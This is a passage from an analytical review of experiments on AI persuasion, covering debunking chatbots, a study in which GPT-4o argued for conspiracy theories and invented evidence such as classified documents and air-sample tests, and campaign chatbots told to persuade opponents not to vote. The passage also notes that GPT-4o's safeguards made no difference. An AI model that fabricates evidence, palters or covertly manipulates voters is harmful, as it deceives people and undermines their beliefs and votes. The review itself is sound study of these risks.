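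In both experiments, half the participants argued with one of Google's Gemini models for at least five rounds. A quarter debated the merits of cats and dogs with the model, and a quarter read 15 fact-checked statements with sources about the attack.

| Fall in belief after the debunking conversation | Trump, 2024 | Kirk, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the chat about cats and dogs | 7.0 points | 7.5 points |
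| Compared with the fact sheet | 5.6 points | 6.5 points |

These effects are roughly half as large as those for older theories, as one would expect if belief change depends largely on evidence. More surprisingly, reading the fact sheet lowered belief by only about a point more than discussing pets. Accurate facts seem to have little effect unless somebody connects them to what the reader believes. The single tailored message in *Just the Facts* fits this explanation, because it worked without any dialogue. But the fact sheet also differed in length from the conversation and did not argue for a conclusion, so tailoring may not fully account for the difference in their effects.

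The advantage over the fact sheet is also less certain in the Trump experiment, where 32 people quit the debunking conversation, three quit the pet conversation and none quit reading the fact sheet. The researchers assumed that the beliefs of everyone who quit had not changed. Under more pessimistic assumptions about who left, the advantage could have been zero. The Kirk result held under these more pessimistic assumptions.

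The researchers then had a language model classify the AI's sentences. The share that used facts and reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower in the Trump conversations than in debunking conversations about older theories. The AI wrote more about how little anyone knew, asked more open questions and recommended credible sources more often. More was known about Kirk's killer, and the AI's approach in the Kirk conversations was closer to its usual one.

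In a 2025 abstract of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, the researchers credited the effect to critical thinking and caution as well as factual rebuttal. This is plausible, but they did not randomly assign the strategies, so they cannot tell which ones changed people's minds. The explanation also does not really conflict with the no-facts result. If nobody yet knows a gunman's motive, that is a good reason to be less sure of a plot, even though it provides little factual information.

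According to the same abstract, people who had the debunking conversation were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about a second attempt on Trump's life two months later. This result rests on 270 believers who returned, and it is a halving of the odds, which is a smaller change than a halving of the probability when many people hold the belief. After Kirk's death, the researchers looked for the same carry-over to conspiracy theories about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan and found none (a difference of −0.5 points, interval −3.3 to 2.4). The Kirk group scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned. In the 2026 version, they call the carry-over only suggestive, which seems right.

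### A test by another team

Costello, Pennycook and Rand co-authored all the experiments described so far in this section. Their *Human-AI dialogue research* lists 16 papers from their team, on subjects from vaccination to charitable giving. The team invented the method and naturally keeps using it, but a weakness in its shared procedures could affect many results at once. The errors in the 2024 data show why outside checks are useful.

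For *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited 554 people in the United States and Britain who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Participants discussed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic with Claude Sonnet 4, while controls chatted about the fire department. Among participants who knew they were talking to an AI, belief fell by 7.9 points compared with controls (interval 5.4 to 10.4). About 12% dropped below the midpoint, compared with fewer than 1% of controls.

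Ballot and colleagues' results are good independent evidence that the conversations work, but they do not replicate *Just the Facts*, because the study did not vary how much evidence the AI gave. The researchers say they did not identify the mechanism, and that information density, politeness and confidence are among the possibilities still to test. Their results hint that politeness may not be essential. They had a second copy of the model rewrite the AI's replies to sound human, and belief still fell even though the rewritten replies were less polite and did less to avoid conflict.

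### Whether facts worked through reason

Even if the conversations worked through facts, they did not necessarily work through reason. The experiments do rule out the crudest alternative, that people believe whatever an AI tells them. The no-facts AI told people that their theory was false, and the warning in the antisemitism experiment gave them an AI's verdict, but neither worked nearly as well as a conversation with arguments. Participants in the overt group also knew the AI's aim, so the effect does not depend on hiding it.

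But removing the facts also makes the AI look less expert. An AI that can give no reasons looks evasive, while one that produces names, dates and figures seems to know the subject. A participant might follow the evidence and see why it undermines her theory, or she might notice only that there is a lot of it and that she has no reply. In either case she would lower her rating after the baseline conversation but not after the no-facts one, so comparing the two conversations can't show which explanation is right.

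Costello and colleagues have two further kinds of evidence. Language models rated the conversations for 16 persuasion strategies, and larger falls in belief were associated with factual argument rather than rapport, storytelling or empathy. However, the AI was responding to whatever people wrote, and someone already willing to reconsider may have drawn more facts out of it. The survey also asked participants whose ratings fell what they found persuasive about the AI's comments. According to the 2025 version, those who felt persuaded overwhelmingly cited its rational, evidence-focused approach. They may have cited evidence because it is the respectable answer, and they may not know what moved them.

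The 2025 version also reported larger effects in people with a more open-minded thinking style, meaning roughly that they think evidence should count against what they already believe. One would expect this if people were weighing evidence. But in the current version, the measure comes from participants in the first 2024 experiment, who completed it about 12 days after their conversation. Some may have described themselves as open-minded because they had recently changed their minds.

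Other results make it harder to treat persuasion by facts as a sign of good reasoning. In separate experiments, Costello and colleagues found that an AI could also increase belief in conspiracy theories through the same sort of conversation, though much less effectively when told to be accurate. When Ballot and colleagues told some participants that they were talking to a person, such as a journalist, belief fell by 13.8 points, compared with 7.9 without that claim, although the AI had the same instructions. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had found no such gap in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, and Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a person, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If the difference is real, people were judging the source as well as the arguments, and they had been misled about the source.

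In 34 of the conversations after Kirk's death, the AI wrongly told participants that nobody had murdered him, which would have misinformed anyone who relied on it for the facts. Only seven of these conversations involved people who counted as conspiracy believers, and leaving them out barely changed the results.

Relying on someone else's facts can be reasonable. Scanlon's view of autonomy allows it when people have good grounds for trusting the source, but Goldberg's also requires them to understand how the evidence bears on their belief. Researchers could test for this understanding by asking people, a week later, to explain why the AI's best point counts against their theory, or by giving some of them replies full of accurate but irrelevant facts. If those replies reduced belief just as much, the facts would have persuaded people for some reason other than their relevance to the theory.

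## When the AI argues for the conspiracy theory

If people in the debunking experiments were weighing evidence, it should be much harder for an AI to talk someone into a conspiracy theory than out of one, because the evidence against most of these theories is much better. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this by having the same model argue both sides. They first posted the paper, with three experiments, in January 2026 as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. The July version, retitled *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, reports four experiments with 3,996 people in total.

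### The same model on both sides

The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and give their reasons for believing and doubting it. A language model checked that the answers expressed real uncertainty, and people who failed the check could try once more. The analysis included only those who then rated their belief between 25 and 75 on the 100-point scale.

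Choosing unsure people makes the comparison fair. Committed believers and committed sceptics differ in many ways besides their beliefs, so talking believers out of a theory and talking sceptics into one would be different tests on different kinds of people. With unsure people, the researchers could randomly assign each person to an AI that argued against the theory (debunking) or one that argued for it, which they call bunking.

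In the first two experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence. One participant initially gave a 49% chance to the theory that the government controls people's behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft. The AI told this participant about supposedly classified documents and laboratory tests of air samples. By the end, the participant was 99% sure and wrote that everyone needed to stand up and demand change.

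The January version reports these average changes in belief, in points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Experiment | Model | People | Rise after bunking | Fall after debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.7 (12.3 to 15.1) | 12.1 (10.2 to 14.2) |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | 814 | 11.9 (10.4 to 13.5) | 12.9 (10.8 to 15.0) |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | 818 | 4.8 (2.8 to 6.9) | 11.2 (9.0 to 13.5) |

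In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at promoting the theories as at refuting them. OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference. Standard GPT-4o tried to persuade people of conspiracy theories as often as the version without safeguards did, as measured by an automated judge from *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025).

These three experiments had no control group that talked with the AI about something else, so the figures for each group are before-to-after changes, not treatment effects. The gap between the two groups, 25.8 points in the first experiment, is reliable because participants were randomly assigned. It is less certain how much of the gap comes from bunking and how much from debunking. If ratings would have fallen by 1.4 points anyway, as they did among the controls in *Just the Facts*, then bunking raised belief by 15.1 points and debunking lowered it by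 10.7. The true correction is probably smaller, because those controls started out as believers and their ratings had more room to fall than ratings near the middle of the scale. The two effects are therefore similar in size, and the small difference between them is weak evidence about which is larger.

Calling one direction true and the other false is also a simplification. Participants chose the theories, the screening accepted borderline cases such as sightings of mythical animals, and a few of the suspected cover-ups may have happened. Costello and colleagues treat conspiracy theories as a stand-in for poorly supported claims, which is fair on average.

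### Better ratings for the AI that misled people

Participants also rated the AI before learning that it might have lied. In the first experiment, the bunking group gave it 6.2 out of 10 for telling them things they had not heard before, compared with 5.1 in the debunking group. The bunking group also rated its arguments as stronger (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5) and found it more collaborative. Both groups considered it about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after bunking and by 0.37 after debunking. The standard model produced the same pattern in the second experiment.

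This has fairly ordinary explanations. Every participant had picked a theory they found half believable, so the bunking AI took their suspicions seriously, while the debunking AI told them they were wrong. Invented facts are also almost always new to the person hearing them.

Still, the ratings count against using satisfaction as a sign of respectful influence. A company that chose between the chatbots by asking users how informative and pleasant they were would have picked the one arguing for a conspiracy theory. The differences are modest (the gap in trust is only about a tenth of a standard deviation), but a useful test of respect would have clearly favored the other chatbot. People who don't know they were deceived can't mark the AI down for it. Asking them again once they know the truth would be more informative.

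### Correcting the participants

After giving their ratings, people in the bunking group read that the AI might have told them falsehoods and answered questions to show that they had understood. They then had a second conversation with an AI that had the full transcript of the first and instructions to identify and correct each false claim. In the first experiment, this was the same model, without safeguards, that had argued for the conspiracy theory. Belief was then 5.8 points below its original level in the first experiment and 3.2 points below in the second.

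Ethics boards at MIT or Cornell approved the experiments. The case for running them is that it is hard to find out whether an AI can mislead people without letting it mislead some, and that the average participant left believing the theory less than before. But some participants may not have ended below their starting point, and anyone who closed the browser early would have missed the second conversation, which was meant to correct the first. The third rating covered only the theory that the participant had discussed. Bunking had also raised belief in other conspiracy theories and trust in AI, but the published procedure doesn't include measuring either again, or checking a few days later that the correction had lasted.

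In the first two experiments, the AI that argued against the conspiracy theories was also free to invent evidence. An automated fact-checker scored the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, 10% of the debunking claims scored below 40, compared with 20% of the bunking claims. The described procedure includes a corrective conversation only for the bunking group, so some people in the debunking group may have been left with a more accurate belief but false reasons for holding it.

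Researchers can reduce these risks by choosing less consequential falsehoods. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had an AI mislead people about puzzles in physics and probability. The consent form warned participants that the study involved some deception, and they received the correct answers at the end. A lasting misconception about billiard balls does little harm, but experiments with such puzzles also reveal less about how people respond to claims of a secret plot.

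### Where truth did better

In the first experiment, debunking and bunking shifted belief by equal amounts on average, but the individual changes were distributed differently. Debunking shifted 16% of people by 40 points or more, while bunking shifted 8% that far. Bunking more often produced small changes, as if it had persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to give it up.

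Costello and colleagues cautiously suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. However, the scale may explain part of the difference. A person who starts above 60 cannot rise by 40 points, and one who starts below 40 cannot fall by 40. The average starting point was 55, so probably more people lacked room for a large rise than for a large fall.

The July version adds a measure involving mock social media posts, on which only debunking had a large effect. This too may reflect an advantage for truth. But people may also be more careful about what they show others than about how they answer on a slider, and may need to find a conspiracy theory very convincing before they are willing to share it publicly.

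The success of the corrections is reassuring, but it doesn't show that true beliefs are sturdier than false ones, because nobody ran the opposite test. The bunking group learned that the AI had misled them and then heard a detailed rebuttal. In the opposite test, researchers would tell people in the debunking group that their AI had misled them and then have another AI argue for the theory. Few ethics boards would be likely to approve that. The corrected participants in the first experiment also ended with belief in the theory about 6 points higher than people who had only been debunked, so some of the effect of being misled may have remained.

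Debunking had its clearest advantage over bunking in the third experiment, where both versions of the AI were instructed to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, while the effect of bunking fell from 11.9 points to 4.8. The fact-checker's average score for bunking rose from 77 in the second experiment to 90, and its average score for debunking rose from 89 to 91.

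The bunking AI failed to advocate the theory in about 15% of its conversations, often because it started out in favour and then turned against it as it brought up accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, so it must have risen by about 8 points in the other 85% to produce the overall average increase of 4.8. (The January version describes the effect in that 85% as 67% smaller than in the second experiment, but its own figures imply that it was about 67% as large.) A little under half of the drop in the average effect from the second experiment therefore came from the AI ending up against the theory, and the rest came from its arguments becoming less persuasive.

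When the researchers compared only theories that the AI would argue both for and against, debunking had a small but real advantage of 3.2 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 6.1.

An AI can still raise belief in a dubious theory by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For instance, it can dwell on the suspicious details of an assassination and leave out the ordinary explanations. In the quarter of bunking conversations with the highest average accuracy, belief rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three experiments. A fact-checker who examines claims one by one will miss most paltering, which was also a limitation of the 2024 debunking study.

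Unlike GPT-4o, OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 refused almost every time the researchers asked it to argue for a conspiracy theory, which shows that a developer can build a model that largely declines the task. Ordinary chatbots also seem to behave well when nobody has told them to mislead. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard asked popular chatbots questions based on false Chinese, Iranian and Russian stories. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and avoided repeating them uncritically more often than search engines did, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

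Refusals and accuracy instructions are useful protections because they change what the AI says, but they don't show that people can recognize a false argument. They also depend on whoever writes the instructions, and a campaign that wants votes may not prioritize accuracy. Models tuned to persuade people about politics became less accurate.

### What the size of a shift can show

If people's beliefs track the evidence, they should move differently depending on which way the evidence points. In the first two experiments, participants were randomly assigned to groups, so the theories and the real evidence about them were similar in both groups. Only the AI's instructions differed, and beliefs moved about equally far in whichever direction the AI was told to argue. A 12-point change in belief therefore doesn't by itself show whether someone moved towards the truth, let alone whether they were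 weighing evidence.

The size of the 2024 debunking results, which made them famous, is likewise no reason to think that participants reasoned well. Experiments that varied what the AI offered people, such as *Just the Facts*, provide better reasons to think so.

One might reply that people can respond sensibly to false evidence. A juror who convicts because of a skilfully forged letter has not reasoned badly if she couldn't have spotted the forgery. A person who hears from an apparently well-informed AI that laboratories have found aluminium in the air has some reason to take the spraying theory more seriously. On this view, people's beliefs did follow the evidence they were given, and the fault lies with the AI that made it up.

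This is a good reply, and the corrections are consistent with it, since people who learned that the claims were false lowered their ratings again. But the size of the shift still does not measure how well people reasoned. We would expect equal shifts if people reasoned carefully from whatever they heard, but also if they gave way to anyone who sounded confident and had a lot to say. The two explanations lead to different predictions when people have something to check a claim against, because careful reasoners should then resist falsehoods more than truths.

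Jones and colleagues have the most direct evidence on this. Their participants answered 30 questions with two possible answers each, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI, that was instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. Across four experiments, the researchers looked at conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its earlier record was not confounded with whether it was right this time. Among people who had been 50% confident, the AI was only about 1 percentage point more likely to persuade them when right than when wrong. At 90% confidence, the gap was about 17 points.

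Most of that gap came from people who were confident and correct, and who became much harder to mislead. The gap also depended on having a discussion. In one experiment, people who saw only a message stating the answer were no more likely to accept it when it was true than when it was false. Discussion apparently gives people arguments they can test, if they know enough to do so.

This supports the reply, and it may explain why bunking worked so well. Costello and colleagues had deliberately recruited people who were unsure, and Jones and colleagues found almost no advantage for truth among such people. Firm sceptics might have been much harder to convince. But the questions were tricky, and people could be confident without knowing the answer. Of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong.

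Whether truth has an advantage can also depend on how the effect is measured. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people for correct answers in a quiz. A control group took it alone and got 70.2% right. Others discussed each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Its honest help raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, and its deception lowered accuracy by 15.1. Deception had the larger effect in percentage points, but honest help had the larger effect as a share of the possible change, since accuracy could rise by only 29.8 points but fall by 70.2.

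Deception seems slightly more effective, but Liu and colleagues point out that people who already get 70% right have little room to improve. The honest AI eliminated about 41% of the errors people would otherwise have made (12.2 of 29.8 percentage points), while the deceptive AI turned about 22% of their correct answers wrong (15.1 of 70.2 percentage points). By that measure, the honest AI's effect was nearly twice as large. Neither measure is obviously the right one, and by both, the deceptive AI misled many people who had money at stake.

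The evidence about the AI's track record is the hardest to reconcile with the reply. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues gave some people an adviser that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and never told them which answers were correct. On the fifth question, about which they were unsure, it persuaded them 89% of the time, compared with 90% for an adviser that had been right four times. Participants rated the bad adviser as wrong more often than the good one, but still relied on it. Another experiment revealed the correct answers, and its last question was one that people had confidently got right. In that experiment, the bad adviser persuaded them only 21% of the time and the good one 67%.

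Many people in these experiments had no means to check the AI's claims, but others saw signs of error and ignored them. Jones and colleagues did not pay people for accuracy, which may matter. In Liu and colleagues' quiz with prizes, people's willingness to follow Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, with no clear decline for its right answers. People who had confidently held on to a correct answer against Claude's arguments also followed its advice less often afterwards. These findings come from exploratory analyses and need repeating, but they suggest that people with a reason to be careful can learn to distrust an AI that misleads them.

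Even where the reply succeeds, it shows only that the participants responded reasonably, not that the AI's influence was acceptable. A participant in the bunking group may have had decent grounds for trusting the AI, given how chatbots usually behave, and may have drawn a sensible conclusion from what it told her. That could satisfy Scanlon's condition for autonomous reliance on others. But according to the accounts based on trickery, the AI would still have manipulated her, because it changed her mind by giving her false beliefs, and this worked because she reasoned well from them.

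## Chatbots that campaigned for candidates in three countries

An AI that changes how people plan to vote has to be judged by what it told them and what they knew about the AI, because a preference for one candidate over another is not true or false in the way a factual belief is. If an AI persuades someone that aircraft spray mind-altering chemicals, the resulting belief is false regardless of the method.

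In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots that campaigned for candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize and regulate psychedelic drugs. *Nature* published the paper with a *Peer Review File* containing the referees' objections and the researchers' replies.

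### The four experiments

In late August and early September 2024, 2,306 Americans rated their candidate preference on a slider from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump) and rated their chance of voting. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to pick the policy issue that mattered most to their vote, and the rest to pick a personal quality, such as integrity. Participants wrote about the issue or quality they had picked, then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI randomly assigned to argue for either Harris or Trump.

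The AI combined GPT-4o with the search service Perplexity, so it could look things up before replying. It received the person's slider score and voting plans, along with instructions to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based". It was also instructed to encourage its own candidate's supporters to vote and to persuade the other candidate's supporters to stay at home, with suggested arguments such as that one vote would make no difference.

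The Canadian experiment had 1,530 participants and the Polish one 2,118. The procedure was similar, but everyone discussed policy and the AI no longer discouraged anyone from voting. The researchers randomly varied the model, using versions of GPT and DeepSeek in both countries and of Llama in Canada. They found no clear differences in how persuasive the models were.

In Massachusetts, 501 people took part in an experiment about a ballot measure in the week before the November 2024 election. Those with strong views on the measure talked with either an AI that argued against their position or one that argued that cats are better than dogs. Everyone else talked with an AI that argued for or against the measure.

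| Experiment | People | Comparison | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | Pro-Trump AI and pro-Harris AI | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canada, standard version | 766 | Pro-Poilievre AI and pro-Carney AI | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Poland, standard version | 523 | Pro-Nawrocki AI and pro-Trzaskowski AI | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Massachusetts, moderate views | 193 | AI for the measure and AI against it | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
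| Massachusetts, strong opponents | 99 | AI for the measure and chat about pets | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Massachusetts, strong supporters | 209 | AI against the measure and chat about pets | 5.6 (2.3 to 8.9) |

The first four results compare two AIs that argued for opposite sides, so each figure is the sum of both AIs' effects. In Canada and Poland, each AI moved people by about 5 points. In the United States, the average effect was about 1.5 points.

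In all three elections, preferences moved more among people who initially opposed the AI's candidate than among the candidate's supporters. Most supporters had begun at or near the end of the slider and had almost no room to move further, so this doesn't mean opponents were more open to argument.

One referee asked whether small movements on a slider matter, since someone who goes from 100 to 98 will still vote the same way. Lin and colleagues had also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. In the United States, Harris's share was 3.1 percentage points higher among people who had talked with her AI than among those who had talked with Trump's. Trump's share was 2.2 points higher among those who had talked with his AI. In Canada, the differences were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre. In the first round in Poland, they were 9.5 points for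 Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

The effects on turnout were weaker. American supporters of each candidate said they were about 2 points more likely to vote after talking with their own side's AI than after talking with the other side's. The AIs failed to discourage opponents from voting, and opponents' stated likelihood of voting rose by a statistically insignificant fraction of a point. In Canada, the AIs had no clear overall effect on either side's likelihood of voting. In Poland, the pro-Trzaskowski AI raised his supporters' likelihood of voting by 4.4 points, but the pro-Nawrocki AI had no clear effect on Nawrocki's supporters. Many people had already said they were certain to vote, which left little room for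 an increase.

All of these results are based on what participants said they intended to do. The researchers could not study real votes because they debriefed participants before the election to avoid influencing the result. A referee objected that people who sign up for surveys and agree to talk with a chatbot may be unusually open to persuasion. Lin and colleagues agreed, and added that campaigns would struggle to get opposing voters, whose views changed the most, to talk to a chatbot.

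### Why Americans moved less

The difference between the two AIs was more than three times as large in Canada and Poland as in the United States. In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers offer three possible explanations. Americans had already heard a lot about Trump, and a fair amount about Harris, so the AI had less to tell them. The American election was between two parties, while Canadians and Poles had more parties to choose from. The American AI may also have weakened its own case by telling opponents both that its candidate was better and that voting was pointless.

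The large effects in Massachusetts fit the first explanation, because those participants were also Americans but had probably heard much less about the ballot measure than about Trump. But the Massachusetts AI did not discourage voting either, so the effects fit the third explanation too. No experiment has varied these factors separately.

The conversations about personal qualities explain only part of the difference between the United States and the other two countries. In the United States, the two AIs moved people about 3.8 points apart when they discussed policy and about 2.0 points apart when they discussed personal qualities. The policy effect is still less than half the effect in either Canada or Poland.

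The advantage of policy over personality is uncertain. An anonymous referee complained that the researchers had run dozens of tests without correcting for the increased risk of false positives. The researchers first replied that no correction was necessary, then added one, and nearly all their conclusions held. But the method they chose can make a borderline result look stronger if many other tests in the same batch are highly significant. The *p*-value for the policy advantage, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, fell from 0.035 to 0.022 after the correction. The batch also included reruns of the main tests with inattentive people removed, so it counted some strong results twice. The main effects on candidate preference are strong enough to hold with or without the correction.

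### What remained after a month

Between early October and 2 November, 84% of the American participants rated the candidates again, on average 41 days after their conversation. Lin and colleagues conclude that about a third of the effect remained. They used a regression to test whether people who had moved further during the conversation were also further from their starting point a month later, rather than comparing the two groups. Each point of immediate change was associated with 0.34 points of change from the starting point at follow-up (interval 0.23 to 0.44). Assuming that everyone who did not return had gone back to their original preference reduced the estimate to 0.25.

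Comparing the randomized groups directly gave a similar estimate, 26% of the original effect. That is about three-quarters of a point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They reasonably say that such a small effect is hard to detect with 1,936 people, and that their regression is more sensitive.

But regression to the mean can produce the same pattern. People whose first rating was unusually high for them tend to give lower ratings both after the conversation and a month later, so the early change will predict the later change even if the AI had no effect. Lin and colleagues defend their method with simulations, but those simulations include no such noise in the first rating. They also say the results are virtually identical without an adjustment for people's starting preferences. But the figure they print for that analysis is 0.72, more than double 0.34, and it exactly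 matches a result from a different analysis, so it is probably a copying error.

A third is a plausible estimate, but the evidence for any lasting effect on candidate preference is much weaker than the evidence for the immediate effect.

### Taking away facts and personalization

To find out what made the American conversations persuasive, the researchers listed 27 strategies drawn from research on political campaigns and suggestions by OpenAI's o1 model. Two other language models rated how much each conversation used each strategy. The researchers used lasso regression, a method that discards predictors that add little, to find the strategies that best predicted how much people's views changed. Politeness, evidence and replies that addressed the person's own concerns predicted larger changes.

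Referees found this unconvincing, and one pointed out that it was only a correlation. Vargiu and Nai, who refereed the paper before writing their commentary on it, asked whether it was surprising that an AI instructed to be polite and factual had behaved that way. The researchers responded with the Canadian and Polish experiments, in which they randomly assigned some people to an AI that could not use a particular strategy.

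| Version of the AI | Canada: difference between the two sides | Poland: difference between the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.0 points | 9.9 points |
| No facts or reasoning | 4.2 points | 2.2 points |
| No personalization | Not tested | 8.4 points |
| No advice on how to persuade | Not tested | 8.1 points |

When barred from using facts, the AI lost more than half of its effect in Canada and more than three-quarters in Poland. It used metaphors instead, comparing Carney to a captain steering a ship through turbulent waters and to a gardener looking after the economy. One referee called the instructions "extremely lobotomizing" because they also banned critical thinking and reasoning. Lin and colleagues replied with examples showing that the AI still wrote coherent messages, but the experiment had removed facts and reasoning together. It therefore shows that people responded to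 reasons of some sort, but not how much of the effect came from the factual claims.

Personalization mattered less than the American correlations had suggested. Removing it in Poland reduced the effect by only 1.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The interval for that change runs from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 2.9, so personalization could still account for a good part of the effect. The researchers first emphasized personalization and switched to emphasizing facts after these experiments, which is a good reason to be cautious about lists of strategies that merely correlate with persuasion.

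In the last version in the table, which answers Vargiu and Nai's question, the researchers told the AI which candidate to support but not how to argue. It used nearly the same strategies, apart from telling fewer stories, and was about as persuasive. These models seem to be polite and use evidence by default. In their commentary, Vargiu and Nai conclude hopefully that "civility and facts still matter". The experiments support the claim about facts, but they didn't test the claim about civility because none of them varied how polite the AI was.

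Lin and colleagues also argue that their results contradict theories of politically motivated reasoning, which hold that people's loyalties keep them from accepting facts that favour the other side. The results count against a strong version of this idea, since a candidate's opponents shifted toward that candidate, and shifted less when the AI gave them no facts. But being open to the other side's claims is an advantage only if those claims are reliable.

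### The accuracy gap

The researchers told the AIs to base their arguments on facts and did not tell them that they could be inaccurate. A Perplexity model with internet access then scored the AIs' claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Most claims scored well, but those for the right-leaning candidate scored lower in all three countries. The gap was 22.5 points in the United States and, in the standard versions, about 6 points in Poland and 2 in Canada. Vargiu and Nai describe the claims for right-leaning candidates as "substantially more inaccurate" across countries, which is fair for the United States but overstates the gap in Canada. In Massachusetts, the claims for the two sides were about equally accurate.

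The American gap in accuracy also appeared when the researchers had 12 other models reply to the opening statements of 400 participants. The pro-Trump replies scored 48.7 points lower than the pro-Harris ones. Opening replies seem to be the least accurate, since the pro-Trump AI in the original conversations became more accurate as the exchange went on.

To check whether AI scores like these are reliable, Lin and colleagues tested a Perplexity model on 207 online articles that three professional fact-checkers had already rated. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the fact-checkers' average rating, while the fact-checkers had a correlation of 0.62 with one another. This comparison favors the AI because averaging three people's ratings removes some of their individual errors. The model's average correlation with a single fact-checker was 0.69, still slightly higher than the correlation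 among the fact-checkers. However, the test used news articles rather than campaign arguments, and a different Perplexity model from the one that scored the American conversations.

They also showed 80 of the AI's evaluations to a crowd of 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, whose average response leaned towards agreement for each one. This offers some reassurance about political bias, but agreeing with a verdict that comes with an explanation is easier than reaching it independently.

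Another referee asked whether a statement such as "Trump is competent" is a factual claim at all. The researchers' examples show why this matters. The checker gave 25 to a passage crediting Trump's tax reforms and focus on jobs with substantial economic growth, partly because the passage ignored trends that had begun under Obama. It gave 0 to a passage praising Harris's transparency, largely because it judged the passage subjective and biased. But it gave 95 to a pro-Trump argument against taxing unrealized capital gains, which it also called biased.

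The scores therefore mix false statements with opinion and one-sidedness, and not very consistently. A gap as large and widespread as the American one probably reflects a real difference in accuracy, but we can't infer from its size how many more false statements the pro-Trump AI made. The results from the 12 other models can't rule out bias in the checker, since the same checker scored them all. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the checks, because the researchers share the conversations only on request, to prevent anyone from using them to train more persuasive models.

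David Rand, one of the paper's two corresponding authors, has pointed out that accurate claims can still mislead by omission. For example, the pro-Trump AI correctly told someone worried about Social Security and Medicare that Trump had publicly promised not to cut them, but it did not mention that his earlier budgets had proposed reducing Medicare spending. The checker flagged the omission and gave the passage a score of 75, but the participant did not see that assessment.

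Inaccuracy did not seem to make the AIs more persuasive. Accuracy was unrelated to how much people changed their views, and the pro-Trump AI was no more persuasive than the more accurate pro-Harris one. But the researchers did not randomly vary accuracy, and a companion study in *Science* found that some methods of making models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

### What the participants knew

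Participants knew that they were talking with an AI, but not that it had instructions to change their vote. The researchers told the Americans that the study's purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental". Participants learned only in the debriefing that it had been trying to persuade them and that they should not treat its messages as impartial advice.

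A voter who reads three messages praising Harris can see which candidate the AI favours, but if she believes the AI is neutral, she may mistake its advocacy for impartial advice and give it more weight than she should. The AI would have argued just as hard for Trump. Scanlon's view of autonomy requires that she have good independent reasons for trusting the AI, and the researchers had given her a false one. Hiding the AI's aim also fails the stricter standard of rational persuasion, even where every claim was true.

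Researchers often withhold an experiment's purpose so that participants behave naturally, and the debriefing limited the harm. But these results may not apply to a chatbot that says it works for a campaign. *Just the Facts* found that warning people that the AI would try to change their minds did not substantially weaken its effect. However, that study was about conspiracy theories, and Lin and colleagues did not test a warning.

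Vargiu and Nai expect that future campaign rules will need to limit political outreach by AI, make developers disclose what they trained their models to do, and ensure people know when they are talking with an AI. The last rule would not have helped the American participants, who already knew they were talking with an AI but needed to know which candidate it supported.

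## What makes a chatbot more persuasive, and less accurate

The election chatbots were much less persuasive when they could not use facts. However, Lin and colleagues did not vary how accurate the facts were, and they tested only a few ways of changing how persuasive a model is. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested many more in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a much larger set of experiments published in *Science* the same week. They had 19 language models argue about 707 British political issues, varying the model's scale, training, instructions and information about the person. They then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

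The three experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025 and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 UK adults, many of whom took part more than once. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on a political issue, and explained their view. Most then talked with a model instructed to move them towards that position. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The effects below are differences in points from a control group that had no persuasive conversation, unless another comparison is given.

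### Bigger models

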